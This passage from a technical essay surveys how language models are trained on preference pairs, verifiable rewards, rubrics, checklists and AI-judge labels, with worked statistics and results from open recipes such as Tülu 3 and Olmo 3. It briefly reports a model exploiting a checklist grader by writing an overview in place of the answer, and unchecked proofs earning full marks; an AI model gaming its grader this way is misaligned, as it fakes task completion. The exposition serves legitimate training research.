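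If training lowers the probability of everything a policy writes, in proportion to how often the policy writes it, the policy doesn't change on average. The losing answers in this version therefore add only noise.

Chen and colleagues' method, SPIN, differs from this version in two ways. It keeps the logistic function, without which the loss has no lower limit, and it takes the losing answers from a frozen earlier model. Neither difference matters at the start of a round, when every pair has the same weight of 0.5 and the frozen model is identical to the policy, so the first step points in the same average direction as fine-tuning. Whatever SPIN adds must come from later steps, when the pairs' weights differ and the policy has moved away from its old answers, or from other differences in the training settings.

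SPIN also trains a model only to match its demonstrations. If the model writes a better poem about a goldfish than the contractor did, training still treats the contractor's poem as the winner. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling. In their experiments, the demonstrations were dialogues written with OpenAI's models, so those models set the ceiling. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a model trained only on demonstrations suggests how far a model can improve beyond such a ceiling.

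### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. For mathematics, the program can give 1 point if the final answer is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. For code, it can run a set of tests. These scores are called *verifiable rewards*, and each is given to a single answer without comparing it to another.

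The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely used way to train on them, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of *G* answers, and the checker gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

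Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As in PPO, it limits the size of each change, and a KL penalty can keep the policy near a reference model. PPO normally trains a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's mean reward. With four answers per group, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
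|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the values depend on how the developer calculates the standard deviation. The table uses the formula that divides by the number of answers. Dividing by one less than that number, as statisticians often do for samples, would change 1.73 and −0.58 to 1.50 and −0.50.

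GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, even if all of them are correct. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of four answers contains no correct one in 81% of cases, and a group of sixteen in 44%. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn*, conclude that GRPO can't teach a model to solve problems beyond its ability. They add a reference answer to the group so that the model can imitate it when its own answers fail.

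GRPO contains comparisons although nobody makes them. Let *q* be the share of correct answers, and let *g*₊ and *g*₋ be the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong answers. Before any limits on the size of the change, the group's total step is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=G\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\big(g_+-g_-\big)$$

With one correct and one wrong answer, a GRPO update points in the same direction as a DPO step. A group with one correct answer and three wrong ones acts like three pairs in which the same correct answer wins. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, attributes GRPO's effectiveness to this emphasis on differences between answers to the same prompt, which keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are rare.

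The comparison still adds no information to the scores. Subtracting a constant from all rewards leaves the average training step unchanged and affects only how noisy it is, by the same identity that cancelled SPIN's losing answers. If a developer rewarded correct answers and ignored wrong ones, the wrong ones would still become less likely, because probabilities add up to one. Relative judgements here are derived from absolute ones, but absolute judgements can't be derived from preferences, because a preference for one answer doesn't show whether either is correct.

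Verifiable rewards leave out whatever the check doesn't cover. If only the final number is checked, a proof with a false step earns full marks when that number happens to be right. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method depends on a verifiable truth, and requests for advice or a poem usually have none.

### Criteria written for each prompt

A rubric replaces the single check of a verifiable reward with a list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat a verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion. They used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. They gave the models a reference answer to each prompt, as a substitute for expert knowledge, and had them label every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

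Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of grading. In the *explicit* version, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c*_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the weights *w*_j by hand to 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In the *implicit* version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

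Fixed weights can produce odd results. In a rubric with two essential criteria, one important, one optional and one pitfall, the weights add up to 3.9. An answer that omits an essential diagnosis but meets every other criterion scores 2.9 out of 3.9, or 74%. So does an answer that misses only the important and optional criteria. A doctor would probably not rate the two answers as equal. The implicit version gave the best results overall, and the researchers describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

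They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on groups of 16 answers and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In the comparison below, every version was trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
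| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own. When the model wrote rubrics without seeing the reference answer, they did hardly better than a plain comparison with that answer, so much of the benefit depended on expert knowledge. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, also did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

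HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which favours models trained that way, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. The gains on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, are safer evidence, but they were smaller, at up to 7% in relative terms over training with a judge that had no rubric, compared with 31% on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues also didn't train a model on human comparisons of the same answers, so their results can't show that rubrics work as well.

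*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to that test. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote yes-or-no criteria for 130,000 user requests by reading several answers of varying quality and listing the ways an answer could fail. The same model graded two new answers from 0 to 100 on each criterion, repeating this 25 times to average out noise, and a program checked exact requirements such as the number of commas. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion, labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred and trained with DPO.

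For comparison, other judges chose the preferred answer. They included the leading reward model Skywork and the same large model without a checklist.

| Test | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
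| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The first two tests measure whether an answer follows explicit instructions, and the checklist did best on them. The other two measure which of two answers to an everyday request a judge prefers, and the reward model did better on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. It still led when the tests corrected for style or length. The paper's title is therefore right about following instructions but too broad for general conversation.

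Checklist training also used comparisons at two points. Checklist scores were used to sort answers into preference pairs before training, and the model saw good and bad answers before writing the criteria. Checklists written from the request alone gave 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3. A developer can also derive criteria from human preference pairs by asking a language model what distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. People can then check the criteria on pairs that the model hasn't seen. This might put into words some of what annotators can't explain, but the information still comes from their comparisons.

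Work from 2026 mostly combines rubrics with other signals. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. In another study it describes, rubrics penalized false reasoning steps in mathematics that checking the final answer would have missed. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from subject-matter experts to guide the rubrics for GRPO.

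### Training on a written specification

Each rubric applies to one prompt, but a company may want the same rules to apply to every prompt. Anthropic's Constitutional AI gives written principles to an AI judge. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024, teaches the rules to the model itself. In the first stage, a model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about which rules apply and then answers. A judge model that also has the policy discards poor examples. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them. The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that scores answers against the policy.

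Nobody writes or compares answers for this safety training. OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to trick it and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in many ways besides this method, so the comparison alone can't show how much the written policy contributed. Like a checklist, a specification covers only what its writers foresaw, and when two rules conflict, somebody has to decide which comes first.

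People therefore shift to writing the policies, the reference answers and sometimes the rubrics, setting the weights, and checking the graders, often with comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues tested their judges on about 3,000 pairs, each containing an answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered version. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and small judges gained most. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, similarly finds that models can do much of the scoring, but people still need to produce benchmarks and their correct answers.

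Graders need to be checked because training exposes gaps in their criteria. In early checklist experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. After seeing this, the researchers added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly.

### How the answer depends on the task

When a program can check answers, people don't need to compare them. The program scores each answer separately, and the training algorithm calculates the contrasts between answers from those scores. This works only for the part of the answer that the program checks. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone. The model could handle quite complex reasoning, but its answers were hard to read and it followed instructions poorly.

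For rule-governed behaviour, such as meeting a format or refusing certain requests, written criteria can replace comparisons if the right person writes them. The checklists came from users' requests, and a dangerous request doesn't contain the reason to refuse it. On the safety pairs in RewardBench, checklist scores favoured the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. The researchers don't offer their method as a substitute for safety training. Deliberative alignment starts from a safety policy because the policy supplies the missing rules.

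Taste and tone are the hardest case. In the checklist study, one user asked for a sentence with the word "dense". One answer described trees so close together that little sunlight reached the ground. The other described a forest floor under "a thick, lush layer of dense vegetation". Both met the criteria, and the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. The Skywork reward model gave them 33.1 and 8.0. The researchers take this as a sign that reward models are too sensitive, and they may be right for a user who only wants the word in a sentence. But a reader who cares about prose may well prefer the first answer, since "thick" and "dense" repeat each other. Someone could add a criterion against repetition, then another for the next fault, but a model can still exhaust a fixed list, as happened with the creative-writing checklist.

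A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can express taste without any written criteria, so pairs aren't strictly necessary even here. But single labels become less informative as the model improves. If people approve of 95% of its answers, each label carries at most 0.29 bits on average, whereas a choice between two approved answers can carry a full bit. KTO's results don't show how much this matters in practice, because its labels came from comparisons and its advantage was clearest in mathematics. A fair test would have one group of annotators rate single answers and another compare pairs, on the same budget, and then evaluate the resulting models on open-ended writing.

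## Can AI judges make the comparisons instead of people?

In AI feedback, a language model reads the two answers and picks the better one in place of a person. The DPO loss works the same way with these labels as with human ones. Whether the resulting model is as good as one trained on human labels depends on how closely the judge's choices match people's and how the developer handles the differences.

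### How a model labels a pair

The developer sends the judge a prompt containing the user's request and the two answers, under neutral names such as "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2". The prompt also shows what counts as better, which may take a single sentence, a list of principles or a few pairs that people have labelled. With early judges, the prompt ended in "The answer is:", and the developer checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "A" or "B". According to Lambert, judges now more commonly write out their reasoning before choosing.

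Developers usually randomize the order of the answers, because many judges favour a position. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. If the new model's answer always comes first, it wins 70% of these pairs. If the order is random, it wins half of them on average, so the position bias adds noise but doesn't favour either model.

Developers also run the same judge several times, or run several judges, and take the majority verdict. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also amplifies any bias the judge has. If each vote independently has a 65% chance of going to the longer answer, the majority of five votes goes to it 76% of the time. Voting therefore improves the labels when the judge is usually right, but makes them worse when people are nearly evenly split and the judge favors one answer.

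Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the first documented large-scale use of AI labels. It had two stages. In the first, a model answered a request, criticized its answer against a written principle and rewrote it, then repeated this with other principles. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the final versions. In the second stage, a judge model received a request, two answers and a randomly chosen principle, and picked the answer that fit the principle better. Anthropic trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. It used the AI labels for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

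When principles conflict, the outcome depends on how often each one is randomly drawn. Suppose one principle favours giving a patient a direct answer and another favours a referral to a doctor. If the judge sees each equally often, half of the labels on such pairs will go each way. By the formula that links shares to margins, the trained model should then treat the two answers as tied, even though nobody decided they were equally good.

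### The early case for replacing people

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early comparison of reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites it as evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for text with minimal loss of performance.

UltraFeedback, a dataset whose pairs come from an AI judge's ratings, then made AI labels the usual training data for direct methods. Lambert calls it the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the boom in DPO. Zephyr, a small open chat model trained on it with DPO, was an early success. Much of the later research on DPO also used UltraFeedback, including experiments by Razin, Geng, Ethayarajh and their colleagues.

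These successes didn't show that AI labels work equally well for every task. Lambert notes that some early claims of full replacement rested on chat tests alone. Later work with broader tests, including reasoning tasks, got the best results by sending a set of difficult pairs to people and most of the others to a model. He knows of no study that has settled the right balance between human and AI labels across many kinds of task.

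### Why more labels don't cure a bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". Noise is error that differs from label to label and averages out, while bias is error in the same direction every time.

Suppose 55% of people prefer a friendly style to a plain one, and a developer wants to estimate that share. With 400 human labels, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. An AI judge that favours the friendly style 65% of the time can label 100,000 pairs, which reduces the standard error to 0.15 points. But its estimate will still be about 65%, ten points too high, however many pairs it labels. A sample of only 25 human labels has a standard error of ten points, so it is about as accurate here as the judge's 100,000.

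DPO makes the difference larger. A 55% share requires a margin of 0.20 between the implicit rewards of the two styles, and a 65% share requires 0.62. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.20 multiplies the odds of a friendly answer relative to a plain one by about 7, and a margin of 0.62 multiplies them by nearly 500. A developer who used the judge's labels would get a model that is almost always friendly, even though the public was close to evenly divided.

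Human comparisons are "low-bias" only in relative terms, since people share biases too. The human raters in the study by Broukhim and colleagues gave longer answers higher scores, and scored the answer they saw second 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Whether a preference for length is an error depends on what the developer is trying to measure. If users like longer answers, a judge that ignores length will give a biased measure of what they prefer.

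### Where AI judges and people part ways

AI judges have three well-established biases. They favour answers in a particular position, longer answers, and answers written by themselves or by similar models. Randomizing the order removes only the position bias from the average, because the other two don't depend on where an answer appears. A judge's preference for its own answers matters most when it also wrote some of the candidates, because training then moves the new model towards the judge's style, and this shift counts as progress.

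Some researchers have trained dedicated judge models in response. Lambert finds that these rarely appear in documented training recipes, partly because developers already train the leading general models extensively for judging. He thinks a separate judge is worth training mainly for tasks with a lot of private information.

Written principles don't remove the judge's own leanings either, because the judge still has to weigh the principles against each other. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how people and models do this on two public datasets of safety comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair each principle favoured. In 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers.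 The researchers then ranked the principles by how often each annotator sided with them in these conflicts.

They then counted how many pairs of principles a judge ranked in the opposite order from the human annotators. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs.

| Judge | Anthropic data | PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model, fitted to the dataset's human labels | 14% | 16% |
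| Mistral-7B reward model, fitted to the dataset's human labels | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

On Anthropic's data, DeepSeek-V3's order of priorities matched the annotators' no better than a random order would. Two much smaller reward models came far closer because they had been trained on other choices by the same annotators.

The general judges were at a disadvantage, though, because Buyl and colleagues asked them which answer was better, while Anthropic's annotators had been looking for harm. The annotators gave "be helpful" low priority, and a judge told to look for harm might have done the same. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which answer some principles favoured. When it found that some principles favoured one answer and none favoured the other, the annotators still chose the other answer 29% of the time, and some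 of those cases may be GPT-4o's errors rather than the annotators'.

GPT-4o disagreed with such a consensus in fewer than 1% of cases. Since GPT-4o had also produced the consensus, this low rate shows that its judgments are consistent with each other, but not how closely they match people's.

In the largest recent measurement, *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared models' rankings of answers with readers' votes. They collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes, and asked four models to rank real answers to the same question. The correlation with the readers' ranking was 0.18 for Claude, about zero for Llama and slightly negative for DeepSeek and ChatGPT. A simple predictor that used scores for an answer's logic, emotion and expression reached 0.36.

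The researchers also asked models to write answers aimed at each level of popularity. The models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step justification as the target rose. Real answers with more emotional appeal and memorable expression tended to get more votes, while those with more explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer. A predictor trained on the models' answers ranked other such answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, but its correlation on real answers was −0.07.

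But votes are a poor measure of preference. They also depend on who saw an answer and when, and a joke can get more votes than a correct explanation. Zhang and colleagues showed people a plain AI answer next to a real one and asked which they would like or endorse. People chose the AI answer 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 68%). The study is good evidence that AI judges don't predict popularity on these sites, but it doesn't show that they disagree with the annotators whose choices train language models. The 60% result suggests that annotators share some of the models' preferences.

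Other differences between AI and human ratings don't matter in a comparison. Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate pairs of replies from 100 conversations, and its ratings averaged 10 points higher than those of the users in the conversations. Ratings by human readers who had not taken part averaged within half a point of the users'. Adding 10 points to every rating would not change which reply in each pair was preferred. But GPT-4o's ratings of individual replies differed from the readers' by 14 points on average, so a uniform shift doesn't explain the whole gap.

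### Human labels as a guide for the judge

A developer can combine a few careful human labels with many cheap AI ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from the company Skywork AI. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. A language model wrote notes on every pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge that particular case. People then used these notes to verify a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and had a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants, but the final verdict had to be their own.

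Each round used this human-verified set in three ways:

1. *To find weak spots.* The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. For every pair it got wrong, they fetched eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For a pair it got right with 60% confidence they fetched four, and at 95% confidence only one.
2. *To guide the judges.* A group of language models labelled the fetched pairs. Their prompt included similar pairs with the human verdicts, in addition to the precautions of random order and repeated votes.
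3. *To choose the best reward model.* The version that agreed most often with the human verdicts went on to the second stage.

The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers kept a pair unchanged if the best reward model agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. A second filter used a reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs. About 5 million pairs passed it without relabelling, because their original labels agreed with that model and with at least one of the other judges.

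The best of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks for reward models. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, averaged 70.4. In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs left the reward model no better than the one the researchers had started with, while about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the earlier record, so the quantity of data alone did not explain the improvement. When the researchers reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added them to the data, the average rose to 88.6, which suggests that many of the public labels had been the wrong way round.

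Liu and colleagues ran two experiments on the first round to isolate the human contribution. One varied who checked the pairs, and the other varied what the human annotators had available to them.

| Who checked the added pairs | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | +0.1 |
| Language models shown similar human-labelled pairs | 0.9 better than language models alone |
| People | +2.3 |
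| People who saw only the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| People who also had the generated notes | +1.1 |
| People with the notes, search engine and other tools | +3.2 |

Human checking helped far more than unguided AI checking, and showing the AI judges some human verdicts recovered part of the difference. The large gain came from people who spent time on each pair and looked things up. People who read two answers and picked one, as most annotators do, added only 0.4 points. That gain could be chance, because in the second experiment the same annotators worked on a different set of pairs in each condition, and reward models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them.

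The experiments don't show whether a language model with the same search engine and tools would have done as well. Many of the benchmark pairs also have one answer that is simply correct, and looking things up is bound to help with those, so the 3.2 points are weaker evidence about tone or taste. The researchers concede that their AI judges may have been too weak, a more serious caveat now that much stronger models are available.

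The evidence for DPO is indirect, because the study measured how well reward models rank answers. A developer could train a policy directly on the 26 million pairs, and better labels should help there too. But the filtering was based on which answer was better, and did not screen for the near-identical pairs that can make DPO lower the probability of good answers. Nearly all the answers came from models other than the policy being trained.

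Liu and colleagues also had a practical reason to use comparisons. They note that AI judges have done better when scoring answers one at a time, but they couldn't get people and several models to apply the same scale, as GPT-4o's extra 10 points illustrate.

### Human labels as a correction

A small sample of human labels can also correct a large set of AI labels already collected. In the example of the two styles, suppose that people and the judge label the same 400 pairs. People favour the friendly style in 55% of them and the judge favours it in 65%, so the judge's bias is about ten points. The judge also favours the friendly style in 65% of its 100,000 labels, and subtracting the bias gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

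The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the judge and the human labels disagree. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, always because the judge alone chose the friendly answer, the standard error is 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 points from the human labels alone. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, in both directions, it is 2.2 points. Above about 26%, the correction adds more noise than the judge's labels remove, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by using only the human labels.

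That limit is easy to exceed. Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which two human annotators agreed on 73–77% of summaries and 63% of Anthropic's dialogues. Even a judge that behaved like a second annotator would therefore disagree with the first on 23–37% of pairs. A developer can address this by averaging several people's labels on each pair or by giving the judge's labels less weight.

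Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss. Let ℓ(z) be the loss on a pair with label *z*, and let ẑ be the judge's label and *z* the human one. With *N* pairs that the judge labelled and *n* that both labelled, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\hat z_j)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

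The first sum is ordinary DPO on the AI labels. The second estimates how much those labels distort the loss. The weight *w* corrects for any difference in source between the AI-labelled and human-labelled answers. It is large for answers more typical of the AI-labelled set than of the human-labelled one, and equals 1 if both sets have the same source.

The bracket is zero when the judge and the human agree on a pair, and when they disagree, it equals the margin by which the policy favours the human's choice. In the worked DPO pair with a margin of 0.7, the losses under the two labels were 1.103 and 0.403, which differ by exactly 0.7. Each disagreement therefore pushes the policy towards the human's choice with a constant force, whereas DPO's own push weakens as the margin grows. With few human labels and a large network, this could lead to extreme margins. The theory avoids this by assuming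 bounded rewards.

Under that and some other assumptions, Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The part of the limit due to the human sample shrinks with the disagreement rate divided by *n*, so halving how often the judge disagrees with people reduces that part as much as doubling the number of human labels.

They tested the method, debiased DPO, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the main experiments, they reversed 40% of the human labels in their datasets at random to imitate a poor judge, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. In a further test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was the judge, and a 30-billion-parameter model stood in for people. Their choices matched on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates at the lower of two sampling temperatures.

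| Task and source of wrong labels | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random reversals | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weaker model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and true labels when the reversals were random, and about 60% when an actual model was the judge. The 60% figure is more relevant because real judges err systematically. In a similar test on summaries, the 30-billion-parameter model was the judge and a more capable model, gpt-oss-20b, stood in for people. A related method based on IPO closed only about a fifth of the gap in that test, but did better when the researchers gave the trusted labels extra weight.

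The baselines don't include a model trained only on the 20% of pairs that had true labels. At a disagreement rate of 40%, the calculation for the two styles suggests that this simple alternative might do as well or better, although training a policy is harder than estimating one percentage. None of the tests paired a real AI judge with real human labels either. The framework is a sound way to combine the two sources, but the tests don't yet show that it helps in practice.

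### Which pairs to send to people

If a developer can afford only a few human labels, an AI judge can help choose which pairs people should label. Broukhim and colleagues found that people agreed with each other more on pairs that GPT-4o rated far apart. Where the AI ratings differed most, a single person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel of about nine people on 76–78% of prompts. Where they differed least, the figure was 49–52%, about chance. Ratings by two other models, from Google and Alibaba, also predicted human agreement.

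The researchers therefore suggest asking two people about pairs with a wide AI gap and three about the others, which saves about a third of the labels on the first group. Their result also qualifies the advice to send difficult pairs to people. One careful person may settle a pair that is difficult because someone has to check a fact. But when the difficulty is that both answers are equally appealing, one person's choice is nearly useless, and the developer needs several people or should record a tie. The study covered only 100 prompts and harmless topics, so the cut-offs may not carry over to other data.

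### Judges that learned from people

AI judges have so far still depended on human comparisons, because developers trained judges such as GPT-4o on human choices.

But an AI judge that depends on old human comparisons doesn't necessarily need new ones. It can apply what it learned from earlier annotators to answers they never saw, and it also draws on the books, reviews and arguments in its pretraining data. If the old choices and the written principles cover what a developer wants, asking people again adds little. This is usually the case for a new chat model that should follow instructions and avoid obvious harm, and AI labels have repeatedly worked for such models.

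Developers still need new human judgements when they want something that the judge's training doesn't settle. The best evidence comes from the study by Buyl and colleagues, in which two small reward models fitted to the dataset's own labels matched the annotators' priorities better than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had also learned from human choices, but they were other people's choices, made for other purposes. The gap might narrow if the judge were given the annotators' instructions or a few of their verdicts as examples. People would still have to supply those verdicts, but a few hundred might be enough, whereas a reward model needs tens of thousands.

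A developer also needs some human labels to check whether the judge is good enough. In the example of the two styles, the developer can't tell from the judge's 100,000 labels alone that they are ten points off, and a second judge trained in a similar way may have the same bias. The developer can find the error by comparing the judge's labels with people's on the 400 pairs that both labelled, if those pairs are typical of what the new model writes.

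## What do developers use to train current models?

The recent recipes with the fullest public documentation train models on preference pairs, but nobody compared new answers by hand to make those pairs. These recipes come from organizations that release their data along with their models. Larger companies seem to rely more on human labels, although there is less public evidence for this.

### Recipes built on AI labels

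Tülu 3 is a family of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Ai2 made its preference pairs. For each prompt, the researchers picked four models at random from a pool to write answers, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and the researchers chose the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The preference data for the 8-billion-parameter model contained 271,409 pairs.

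About 20,000 of those pairs needed no judge. GPT-4o relaxed one requirement in each prompt, such as a word limit, so that an answer to the new prompt broke the original requirement. That answer became the rejected answer to the original prompt.

The choice of judge model made little difference. Ai2 trained models on labels from five judges for the same 10,000 prompts, and the models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. The training settings mattered more. An early version of Tülu 3 scored 55.7 before preference training and 55.2 after ordinary DPO. Length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, gave scores from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings. A developer who compared human and AI labels under a single setting could therefore blame the labels for a low score that the setting caused.

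Ai2 also took the prompts from existing preference datasets, including the human-labelled HelpSteer2, and used its own pipeline to generate and label new answers. Models trained on the new pairs did better than models trained on the original pairs. This supports the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o labels better than people do, because the answers changed along with the labels.

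The researchers did train a reward model, to compare PPO with DPO on the same pairs. PPO scored slightly lower on average and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. They trained the reward model only once and did not tune it, so the comparison is better evidence about compute than about quality. The final recipe uses DPO, followed by PPO with verifiable rewards on about 30,000 prompts. In that last stage, a reward model provides only the starting weights for the network that predicts the expected reward.

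Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Tülu 3's preference pairs for ordinary answers. For answers with written-out reasoning, Hugging Face made new pairs by treating Qwen3-32B's output as better than Qwen3-0.6B's. None of the answers came from SmolLM3 itself. Hugging Face trained on both sets with anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO that it found more stable. It used neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Hugging Face reports that SmolLM3 outperforms Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, so a developer can release a competitive small model without collecting comparisons of its own answers. Hugging Face did not test whether such comparisons would have improved the model.

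### Pairs that express nobody's preference

Ai2 relied even less on judgement for its next model family, Olmo 3. For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a set of 200,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. This follows the rule that Geng and colleagues tested, where the larger model's answer is always preferred, but with a far wider gap in size. Ai2 turned to this method because further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers made the model worse. Pairing the same kind of answers with much weaker ones improved it.

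Developers had used preference training mainly to align models with human values. Ai2 used it here to improve reasoning, but most other open reasoning models of the time were trained without it, so some developers had already stopped using preference pairs for mathematics and code. Ai2 still found the pairs useful because reinforcement learning generally gave better results after DPO than directly after fine-tuning.

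Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, was trained on pairs with two main kinds of label. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 pairs follow the size rule, a GPT model judged another 125,000, and 10,000 cover conversations with several turns. Ai2 tested different sources of pairs on a 7-billion-parameter development version.

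| Pairs used for DPO | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Pairs made for the previous Olmo | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models writing the answers | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 |
| Size rule and judge together | 60.4 |

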